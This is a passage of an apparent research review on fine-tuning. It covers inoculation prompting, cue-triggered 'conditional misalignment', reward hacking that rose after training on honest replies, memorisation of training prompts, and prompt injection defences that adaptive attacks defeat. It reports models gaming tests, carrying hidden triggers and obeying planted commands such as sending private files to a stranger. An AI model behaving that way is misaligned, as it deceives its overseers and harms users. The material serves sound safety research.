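Inoculation can also target only some of the examples. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half. The resulting model reliably answered in French, whereas a model trained without the prompt answered in Spanish about 60% of the time.

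For the insecure code, the inoculation prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting model still wrote insecure code when asked for programs, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. The same prompt also worked on a dataset of replies that game a scoring rule and on one that contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but training on them also causes emergent misalignment.

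### Irrelevant prompts

Any fixed sentence in the training data might have this effect, simply because its absence makes the test look different from training. To check this, Tan and colleagues tried several prompts on the insecure code. A prompt describing a model whose code often has a subtle error worked about as well as the "malicious, evil" prompt. A placebo used nearly the same wording but replaced the mention of the error with a remark that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless marker worked.

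They also used training data in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when a special string appeared in the user's message. The "malicious, evil" prompt did little to prevent misalignment in this case. But a prompt that said the assistant was evil only when the message contained an unusual token prevented most of it, even though the prompt didn't name the token.

Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly cruel advice. Neutral instructions and random sentences left 95% to 97% of the trait in place. Sycophancy prompts, which target a different fault, had effects that varied with their wording. With them, the model's "evil" score ranged from 12 to 84 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 92 without inoculation.

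Relevance is hard to judge from the wording, though. "You are evil" worked much less well than prompts containing the word "malicious". Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. After this training, it named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding "You hate owls" to the training data prevented the increase, while a prompt about loving birds did not. In that case, a prompt's effect seems to depend on whether it mentions owls, rather than whether it asks for the trait.

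### Why a request for a trait can reduce learning

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A small calculation shows how this could work. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token k a score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the training reply contains token t, the gradient of the penalty with respect to that token's score is

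∂(−log p_t)/∂z_t = −(1 − p_t)

Training therefore pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p_t. As an invented example, suppose the next token in a reply is a Spanish word, and the system prompt asking for Spanish raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.60.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the Spanish word | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Penalty, −log p | 3.91 | 0.51 |
| Gradient factor, 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.40 |
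| Rise in log-odds needed to reach a probability of 0.95 | 6.8 | 2.5 |

The first push is less than half as strong, and the model needs to change much less. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays almost as strong. This difference between the traits matters more than the overall size of the gradient, because common optimisers partly cancel a uniform reduction in gradient size.

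Grant and colleagues measured Qwen's loss on the cruel replies before any training. It averaged 3.70 per token, compared with 3.36 when the prompts asked for an evil assistant and 3.83 when the prompts were neutral.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea in a two-stage experiment. They first taught Qwen to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German replies. The model began to speak German as Bob too when the system prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant.", but it kept speaking Spanish as Bob when the prompt was "You are Alice." Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not limit the spread of German in this way. The second-stage data was the same with or without the first stage, so the difference came from what the model already associated with Alice. The effect was weaker in another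 version, where the model had learned to associate Alice with capital letters.

Lower surprise is probably not the whole explanation, because a method can prevent a trait without making the training replies more predictable. Grant and colleagues also studied preventative steering, which adds a vector for the trait to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. This also protects the model, but it raises the loss at the strengths where it protects well.

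They also found that varying the inoculation prompt makes it less effective. After training on sycophantic replies, the model's sycophancy score was 94 without inoculation. It averaged 6 when every example had the same inoculation prompt, but was 41 when each example had one of three prompts chosen at random. This gap suggests that some of the protection comes from the model associating the trait with one exact piece of text, because if only predictability mattered, alternating between prompts should work about as well as repeating one.

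### The trait can remain behind a cue

The calculation above doesn't show how the remaining learning changes the model. The model can lower its loss on inoculated data by becoming slightly more malicious on all prompts, or by becoming malicious only on prompts that resemble the training prompt. Tests that don't include such prompts can't detect the second change.

Tan and colleagues had already seen signs of this when models inoculated against the effects of insecure code became misaligned again under the system prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues then looked for such cues systematically and called the effect conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they returned to the educational control and framed the test questions as class material, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed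 near zero under the same framing, so the framing alone doesn't explain the misalignment. In GPT-4o, however, the rate for the educational control was only 0.3%.

The same thing happened with two common remedies that don't alter the prompts: mixing bad examples with good ones, and training on good ones afterwards.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned answers with the cue |
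|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | Question framed as class material | 7.1% |
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | GPT-4o | 0% | User is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer must be a Python string | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer must be a Python string | 31.2% |
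| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | Answer must be a Python string | 0.41% |

The recipes are the clearest case of a model learning from user requests. In the training data, the assistant added poison only when the user wanted a fish dish. After training, the model gave bad answers when a conversation touched on the sea, and the misbehaviour went beyond recipes. The data contained no added instruction. The last row is more reassuring, because enough ordinary training afterwards removed nearly all the effect.

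To test inoculation prompting, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" system prompt, then tested the resulting models with other system prompts. Innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." brought back substantial misalignment, and the highest rate for these models was about 31%. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. These comparisons matter more than the high rates under the inoculation prompt, because that prompt is an explicit request for malice.

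In a more extreme case, the training data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also included in the tests. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers also inoculated ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, four of the ten never gave that name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, compared with 31% without inoculation.

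The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, in 0% to 90% of answers depending on the training run. So did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, about how a well-known person from the twentieth century might answer, a much narrower set of cues brought the name back. The outcome evidently depends a lot on the wording and on chance, so these rates are poor predictions for other datasets.

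### What makes a cue work

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) partly explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can bring a trait back. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

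The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each, they recorded the model's internal state just before its reply and compared it with the average state on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the states were, the more misaligned the answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7B models and 0.77 for the 14B models. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. When the inoculated trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for internal similarity and slightly negative for textual similarity.

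*Story Imprinting* also uses similarity between internal states to explain how characters' traits reach the assistant. Kwon and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, because they didn't change the internal states to see whether the behaviour followed. It still suggests that a developer can't find all the cues by listing prompts that read like the original.

Some kinds of training data make the prompt a weaker cue for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had. This fits the idea that surprise matters, since a model's own replies are already likely under the prompt. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't reduce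 its misalignment.

Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers also helped. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time in an earlier run without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on replies with full reasoning. Part of that drop has another cause, because training on the same replies with the reasoning removed also lowered the rate, to 6.3%.

These two factors may help explain why Anthropic has had better results with its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report by Monte MacDiarmid and others that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own replies and reasoning. The report's evaluations didn't include the inoculation prompt, so they may have missed some conditional misalignment.

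### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

If the problem is that users can type something close to the inoculation prompt, one remedy is to supply the trait without text. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this with adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns from data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Before deployment, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

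In three experiments where inoculation prompting had left surprising cues, the researchers tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. The basic adapter added no new cues. An automated auditor that searched for harmful prompts also found none beyond those that already worked on the original model, though the researchers treat this as weak evidence.

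Adapters also work for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one experiment, a model trained on French text in a cipher it couldn't write beforehand. The aim was to teach it the French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher can't make the encoded words much more likely, so by the argument from surprise it should offer little protection. Inoculation prompting did fail in this experiment, while the adapter method succeeded. The adapter method also suppressed hate speech that a safety-trained model had refused to produce on request.

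However, the basic adapter preserves less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting does. Two variants, which learn when to weaken the adapter, preserve more of the trait, but some of the cues return. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell by how much.

In the control experiments, a frozen adapter with random values gave no protection, so inoculation requires an adapter that carries something the model can use. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, along with the wanted one. Some of the benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the model associating whatever it learns with the presence of the adapter, as it can with a prompt.

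### Giving a new token a meaning

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) also used a prompt, but built it around a new word, a "quarantine" token that they added to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in a mode named after that token and well everywhere else. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between general pretraining and SFT. They next fine-tuned the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

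The model gave risky advice in response to 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same wording in its fine-tuning prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively. The model still picked up benign habits from the same replies, such as writing in German. The effect of the system text therefore depended heavily on whether the model had first been trained on documents about it.

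Much of the protection against broad misalignment came from having a familiar special context at all, rather than from the token's exact meaning. Some models were trained instead on documents in which the token makes an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changes nothing. On average, these documents reduced broad misalignment by 13 points, compared with 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour. The token's meaning mattered more for risky advice, where the reductions were 9 and 32 points.

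The model also gave risky advice without the special token. When the researchers told it in ordinary words that it was "in quarantine mode", it gave risky advice 51% of the time. Prompts using "sandbox" and "simulation" led to risky advice 38% and 43% of the time. None of these prompts had caused risky advice before the fine-tuning. Plain inoculation prompting matched or beat the new method on most measures, and the new method worked inconsistently on smaller and larger models.

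Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, had more success by removing the token before deployment. They first trained the new token's meaning on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the whole system prompt, mixing in clean examples that had other prompts. On their main tasks, typing an English description of the trait brought back misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers from models inoculated in English, but in at most 8% of answers from models inoculated with the token.

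The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. After this training, Qwen3.6-27B endorsed users' wrong answers 27% of the time, about as often as with no inoculation (30%) and more often than after inoculation in English (18%). On two of the three models tested, an attacker with access to the parameters could construct strings that brought back part of the misaligned behaviour. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method doesn't delete the behaviour but hides it in a region that ordinary text rarely reaches.

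### When the inoculation prompt also carries loss

In most of the work with GPT models, the loss excluded the prompts, so the results show how system text and user requests work as context, but not what happens when a model also learns to predict them. Grant and colleagues provide a rare comparison. They computed the loss on every token and failed to reproduce the selective result of Tan and colleagues. Their inoculation prompt for Spanish also suppressed the capitals.

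To find out why, they changed the loss mask and then the rest of the training recipe. The table gives the share of text in capitals after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on capitalised Spanish replies. Inoculation reduced the Spanish to almost nothing in every row.

| Training replies | Recipe | Capitals, no inoculation | Capitals, inoculated against Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Grant and colleagues, loss on every token | 99% | 35% |
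| Translations | Grant and colleagues, loss on replies only | 100% | 92% |
| Translations | Tan and colleagues, loss on replies only | 100% | 98% |
| Model's own Spanish | Grant and colleagues, loss on every token | 97% | 3% |
| Model's own Spanish | Tan and colleagues, loss on replies only | 99% | 58% |

The first two rows differ only in the loss mask. Including the prompt in the loss made inoculation much less selective, so it also blocked a habit the prompt didn't mention. The last row shows that the source of the replies matters too. In the reverse experiment, inoculation never became selective. An inoculation prompt about capitals suppressed most of the Spanish even under Tan and colleagues' recipe, and Grant and colleagues couldn't resolve the discrepancy.

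The same effect appeared in a milder form with the cruel advice. With loss on every token, inoculation left an evil score of 32, and in a companion test with capitalised replies the model kept 55% of the capitals. With loss only on the replies, the evil score was 24 and the model kept 75% of the capitals. Masking the prompt therefore gave better protection and did less damage to the harmless habit.

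Nobody has established why. Learning to predict the inoculation prompt may strengthen the model's internal representation of it, tying everything in the replies to that text. Or the extra targets may simply leave less weight for the replies, so that the model doesn't learn the weaker lessons once inoculation has reduced the training pressure toward them. The models without inoculation learned both habits almost perfectly under either mask, but slower learning might not show in scores that close to the maximum. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the loss from the inoculation sentence alone while keeping it on the users' questions.

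The educational control needs a similar test, since no published experiment appears to have compared training on it with and without loss on the users' messages. With that loss, a model would learn to write requests for insecure code as well as to answer them. This might not change the requests' protective effect, or it might make the model associate insecure code more strongly with teaching.

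## Whether models absorb instructions found in training prompts

In the conversation about rodents, the system text tells the assistant to answer in at most one sentence. A model trained on thousands of conversations with that line might be able to recite it. It might give one-sentence answers only when the line is present, give them in every conversation, or learn to ignore the line. People loosely call all of these outcomes "absorbing" the instruction, but each comes from a different training set-up.

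| What the model learns | A set-up that teaches it | Replies with the instruction | Replies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recite the instruction | Loss on the system text, which recurs in many examples | Either length | Either length |
| To obey it when it is absent | One-sentence replies, with the system text removed | One sentence | One sentence |
| To obey it only when it is present | One-sentence replies with the system text, longer replies without it | One sentence | Longer |
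| To ignore it | Longer replies despite the system text | Longer | Longer |

A model can memorize an instruction without following it, so researchers need to test recitation separately. To distinguish the other outcomes, they have to test the model both with and without the instruction.

Datasets in which every example has the same instruction leave the outcome open, as with the "Tinker Tinker" persona.

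Developers can control whether a model absorbs a prompt's instructions by varying the prompt during training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company taught a large open model its identity. Half of the examples used Reflection's default system prompt and half used a generic one, so the model had to give the same answer under both. For instructions that should apply only some of the time, Reflection used reinforcement learning on conversations where, for instance, an instruction is conditional or a later message replaces it.

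### Replies written with an instruction and trained without it

Context distillation is the most direct way to make a model follow an instruction that isn't in its prompt. The developer adds the instruction to a user's message, and the model writes a reply. The developer then removes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the message and reply alone.

Let p₀ be the original model and p_θ the model in training. If the replies are samples from the original model with the instruction, the average loss is

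E[−log p_θ(y | x)] = H(p₀) + KL(p₀(· | I, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

The first term measures how varied the original model's replies are when it is given the instruction, and training can't change it. The second measures how far the model being trained, which doesn't see the instruction, is from the original model that does. Lowering the loss therefore teaches the model to act as if it had been given the instruction. Some versions of the method train the model to match the original's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives more information per example than a single sampled reply.

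Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the name "context distillation" in 2021, when they trained a model to behave as if a long prompt of sample conversations were still present. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, credit the method to a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues and compare another technique with it. Their prompt contained 16 worked examples of a simple task instead of an instruction, and their model was the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows the model's accuracy on new items.

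| Task | Original model, examples in the prompt | After context distillation, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Capital cities | 97.0% | 88.3% |
| Past tense | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| English to French | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| Doubling a number | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Adding seven | 83.9% | 79.2% |
| Average | 89.3% | 88.0% |

The original model averaged 0.3% without the examples, so distillation kept nearly all of their benefit. The distilled and prompted models' averages are misleadingly close because the distilled model did much better on the doubling task. It was about five points worse on the other five tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters on the same 16 examples averaged 86.5%, so distillation had no clear advantage here.

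What a model learns this way may depend on the wording of the question. Skianis and Likas tested another model, fine-tuned on the examples, with questions in an unfamiliar format. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 48%, while the original model with the examples in its prompt still scored 89%. They didn't report this test for context distillation.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to convert instructions in ordinary words into parameter changes without gradient training. The method runs the model with and without the instruction, measures the difference inside each layer, and calculates a parameter change that reproduces the average difference. It builds on an earlier proof that a piece of prompt text affects any one token exactly as a temporary change to the parameters would.

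With an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely, about 6.7% of Gemma 3 1B's rewrites were toxic, compared with 90.5% of the original comments. When a single average change to the model replaced the instruction, 6.2% were toxic, but the rewrites kept less of the comments' meaning. On capital cities, accuracy was 79.0% with the instruction and only 47.6% with the change. Such a change seems to capture a general manner better than a request for many different facts.

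Long character descriptions are closer to the system prompts that developers write. In *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gets a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and another gets a summary of about 100. The copy with the summary writes the replies, and training moves its predictions towards those of the copy with the full profile. When given only summaries, the trained model kept 86% of the performance it had with full profiles. A model trained by ordinary fine-tuning with the full profiles present kept 71%.

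One would expect that difference if training with an instruction present makes a model more dependent on it. But the two methods also differ in who writes the training replies, and the test characters may not have appeared in training. Some of the gain could come from a model getting better at filling in a character from a summary.

Developers can also do context distillation unintentionally. They often have a model write training replies under a detailed system prompt and then store only the conversation. Doan and colleagues, for instance, removed the description of the user before training on replies that the description had shaped. Changing the loss mask doesn't affect this, because the deleted text isn't in the training example and the instruction remains only through its effect on the reply.

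### Honest answers to a prompt that asked for cheating

Filtering the replies may not solve the problem either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model hacked 28% of the time.

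The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these replies without the system prompt, then tested it on new problems of the same kind. It hacked significantly more often than before, although every program in its training data was honest. When they kept the system prompt while training on such replies, the model hacked less than before.

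They use the term "recontextualization" for changing the prompt between writing the replies and training on them. It is a form of context distillation with an extra step that throws away every reply in which the model did what the prompt encouraged.

The replies contained reasoning as well as code, but the filter looked only at the code. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model notes the mistake and considers adding a condition to work around it, but then writes a correct program. According to a judge model, half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong.

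A rough calculation shows how honest answers could increase cheating. Let q be the share of replies whose reasoning considers special-casing, a the rate of hacks among those replies, and b the rate among the others. The overall rate is

P(hack) = qa + (1 − q)b

Training on honest replies should lower both a and b, but it also moves q towards its value in the training data, which is high because the system prompt encouraged such reasoning. The following numbers are invented.

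| | q | a | b | Overall rate of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely considers hacking, before training | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Model that usually considers hacking, before training | 90% | 50% | 2% | 45.2% |
| Either model, after training | 40% | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |

When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's replies, hacking increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Each model hacked more when trained without the system prompt than when trained with it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a hidden signal that only copies of the same model can pick up, though such a signal may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

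The explanation based on reasoning is plausible, but the researchers didn't run the most informative test, training on the programs alone. If hacking still rose, something in the honest code itself would have to be the cause. The result also comes from a single kind of programming task and a multiple-choice variant.

One reader suggested that filtering had removed the problems where hacking is most natural and left those where the model talked about hacking but didn't do it. The researchers replied that, with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest solution even to problems where hacking was a natural approach.

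Another reader objected to a comparison in the post, in which recontextualized training on honest replies caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training kept the system prompt that asked for hacks. Such a request works like inoculation prompting and probably reduced what the model learned from the hacks, so the comparison makes the honest replies look worse than they are.

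Training a model under a neutral prompt on replies written under a permissive one teaches it to treat permissive reasoning as normal. By the same logic, a developer could make careful reasoning the default by having the model write replies under a prompt that discourages cheating, then training on them without that prompt. In both cases, the developer has to check each reply on its own and also ask whether the training prompt would normally produce that kind of reply.

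### Reciting the prompt

Deleting an instruction from the training example at least keeps the model from learning its exact words, unless a reply quotes it. If the instruction stays and is included in the loss, each pass over the data makes the model more likely to produce those words. When 10,000 examples share a system line, the model is trained to predict that line 10,000 times per epoch. Such a line should be easy to memorise, but the best measurements of memorisation concern users' questions.

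In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest provider could tamper with a model before release so that it later reveals other developers' training questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples for five epochs with loss on every token, the TRL library's default, and repeated the run with the questions excluded from the loss. The match score measures how much opening text the model's output shares with the closest training question.

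| Model before fine-tuning | Loss on users' questions | Average match | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Tampered with | Yes | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| Tampered with | No | 5.2% | 14.3% |

Masking the questions removed most of the match, even in the model built to reveal them. The remaining 5.2% may not reflect memorisation, since unrelated questions often begin with the same few words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't memorise questions excluded from the loss, but this overlooks replies that restate the question. The table also omits the case that matters to most developers, an untampered model trained with masked questions, so it can't show how much masking helps there.

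A model that leaks its training questions can expose customers' messages, medical details or prompts that a company paid experts to write. Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word in the worst realistic case they tested, using only the finished model's answers. Training for more epochs made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to training, cut the average match from 50.9% to about 1% in a test on maths problems. But it also cut the model's accuracy from 14.0% to at most 4.6%.

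How often a text appears in training can be a weak predictor of whether a model will reproduce it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal details that appear in a model's inputs but not in its intended answers. On hospital records, the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was raised about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that models memorise text more readily when it helps with the task. If so, a system line that determines the form of every reply may be easier to memorise than boilerplate that doesn't affect the replies.

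Their work also shows why a test for recitation needs a baseline. On synthetic financial documents, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.0% of the personal details before training on the data and 11.3% afterwards. Most of the apparent leak therefore came from guesses, which stock names such as John Doe made easier. On the real hospital records, fine-tuning increased the number of correct names for some models and reduced it for others. Szep and colleagues varied the language, task, model size and safeguards but not the loss mask, so these results don't show how much masking would have helped.

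Later training may not remove what a model memorises during fine-tuning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which data memorised at this stage usually remained memorised after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study found little sign that models memorise data from the reinforcement learning itself.

A model that reveals its system prompt may be copying text from its context rather than recalling something it memorised. It can learn to do this from training replies that quote the prompt. Reflection removed training conversations in which the assistant disclosed system or developer instructions without good reason. Masking the system prompt wouldn't have had the same effect, because the disclosed words also appear in the reply, where the model is still trained on them.

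### Commands planted in documents

Sometimes the developer wants the model to ignore an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a detailed summary of a web page, and the page contains the line "Answer in at most one sentence." The model should still write the detailed summary, because the line has no authority. Planting such a command in a document or a tool's output to take control of a model is called prompt injection. The command may tell the model to send private files to a stranger.

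Defensive fine-tuning uses examples to teach a model to ignore commands planted in its input. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reserved markers to separate the user's request from the material it refers to. Some training examples have a command planted in that material, and the target reply carries out only the user's request. The planted command is in the model's context, but the model gets a lower loss by ignoring it.

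This training makes the right reply more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. SecAlign, a later method from Chen and colleagues, adds a reply y_bad that obeys the planted command to each example. It then trains the model to widen the gap

log p(y_good | x) − log p(y_bad | x)

where x includes the user's request and the planted command. This directly penalises obedience to the command. Chen and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training data. Meta later released open models with a version of this defence built in.

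Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities tested 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign, with attacks designed for each. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Defensive fine-tuning therefore makes casual attacks much less likely to work, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a determined attacker. Developers still treated the problem as open in 2026. Reflection's report on Beam has a section on prompt injection, along with outside tests by the security company Gray Swan.

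The model also has to learn when to ignore instructions in documents and when to follow them. A user may legitimately ask an assistant to follow the steps in a file, and a model trained only on replies that ignore such instructions might refuse or overlook the steps. The training data needs examples of both, and the model needs some way to recognise which text comes from whom, usually role tags.

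Fine-tuning can teach the opposite lesson just as easily. If the replies in a dataset follow commands found in documents, the model learns to follow such commands, whether those examples were included carelessly or on purpose. Masking the documents does not prevent this, because the model learns the behavior from the replies. So developers have to check how the replies handle the instructions that precede them.

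### What the loss mask can and can't control

Of the four outcomes, recitation is the one the loss mask controls most clearly. Masking an instruction removes the direct pressure to learn its words, and the main exception is when a reply quotes them. The replies, and whether the instruction is left in the training example, mostly determine whether a model obeys the instruction always, only when it is present, or never.

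The mask may still have some influence on obedience, since loss on the inoculation prompt made inoculation less selective in Grant and colleagues' experiments.

A model might also come to obey an instruction just from learning to write it, as the Pangolin model learned to answer in German from descriptions alone. A system text such as "You always answer in one sentence" also describes the assistant, so loss on it could have the same effect. The effect would probably be weaker, because a system text usually repeats the same words and the replies in the dataset show the model directly how the assistant behaves. Researchers could test this by putting loss on a system text that the replies neither follow nor contradict, such as a rule about how to answer questions on a subject that never comes up in training. They could then ask about that subject without the system text and compare the answers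 with those of a model trained with the same text masked.

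## What role tags teach about who is speaking

Several earlier arguments depend on role tags to distinguish speakers. The tags might stop users' habits from reaching the assistant's replies, and they should help a model recognise which instructions came from the user. But developers rarely train a model to name the speaker. It learns what the tags mean from conversations in which a message's tag, writing style and position nearly always indicate the same speaker, so it could learn to identify speakers by their style instead of their tags. It could also learn to rely on a statement more or less depending on its tag.

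### Which speaker's statement the model repeats

*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan et al., 2026) tests whether a role tag affects how much a model relies on a statement. In its test conversations, the user and the assistant give different values for the same item. In one, the user says that a jar contains 23 paperclips, the assistant later says 54, and the user then asks how many there are. Nothing in the conversation shows who is right. The main test uses 2,988 simpler conversations, in which the speakers assign numbers to letters or colours to objects.

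The score compares the number of answers that match each speaker:

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

The score runs from −1, where the model always repeats the assistant's value, to 1, where it always repeats the user's. On the letters, GPT-4o gave the user's value 72.9% of the time, the assistant's 12.8% of the time and neither 14.3% of the time. Its score is therefore (72.9 − 12.8) / (72.9 + 12.8), or 0.70. On the colours it scored 0.86, for an average of 0.78. The user's value comes last in half of the conversations, so a model that always repeats the latest value scores zero.

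Pan and colleagues tested 52 models, half of them commercial and half open. The scores below follow from the answer counts in the paper.

| Model | Letters | Colours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
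| Qwen2.5 32B, chat version | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

Base models were mostly near neutral, many chat models leaned towards the user, and reasoning models were close to neutral. The later Claude and GPT models in the test also leaned less than their predecessors, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier. The paper's text also puts GPT-4.1 near 0.8, but the paper's counts give 0.22. The smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, at 0.74, is closer to the figure in the text.

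Average scores can hide large differences. GPT-5 slightly favoured the assistant on letters and strongly favoured the user on colours, so it doesn't have one general level of reliance on users. The base version of Qwen2.5 32B was not neutral, and its chat version scored only 0.13 higher, although the underlying probabilities changed much more. On colours, the average gap in log-probability between the user's answer and the assistant's grew from 0.6 to 15.8.

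A model can score near zero without weighing the two speakers against each other. Pan and colleagues read 100 reasoning traces from each of two models. In 88 of QwQ's traces and 65 of those from the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model ended up looking for the most recent value, whoever had stated it. Explicit preferences for either speaker were rare and roughly balanced. These models seem to reach neutrality by treating the conversation as a series of updates, which makes the tag irrelevant.

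A model is sometimes right to favour the user's statements over the assistant's. Someone who asks about a jar on their own counter probably knows more about it than the assistant does, and someone who sets a variable to 5 usually wants it to stay at 5. The score shows that a model has learned to use the two speakers' statements differently, but whether it should depends on the subject. A tutor, for instance, should often keep to its own answer when a student gives a different one.

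### How further training changes the lean

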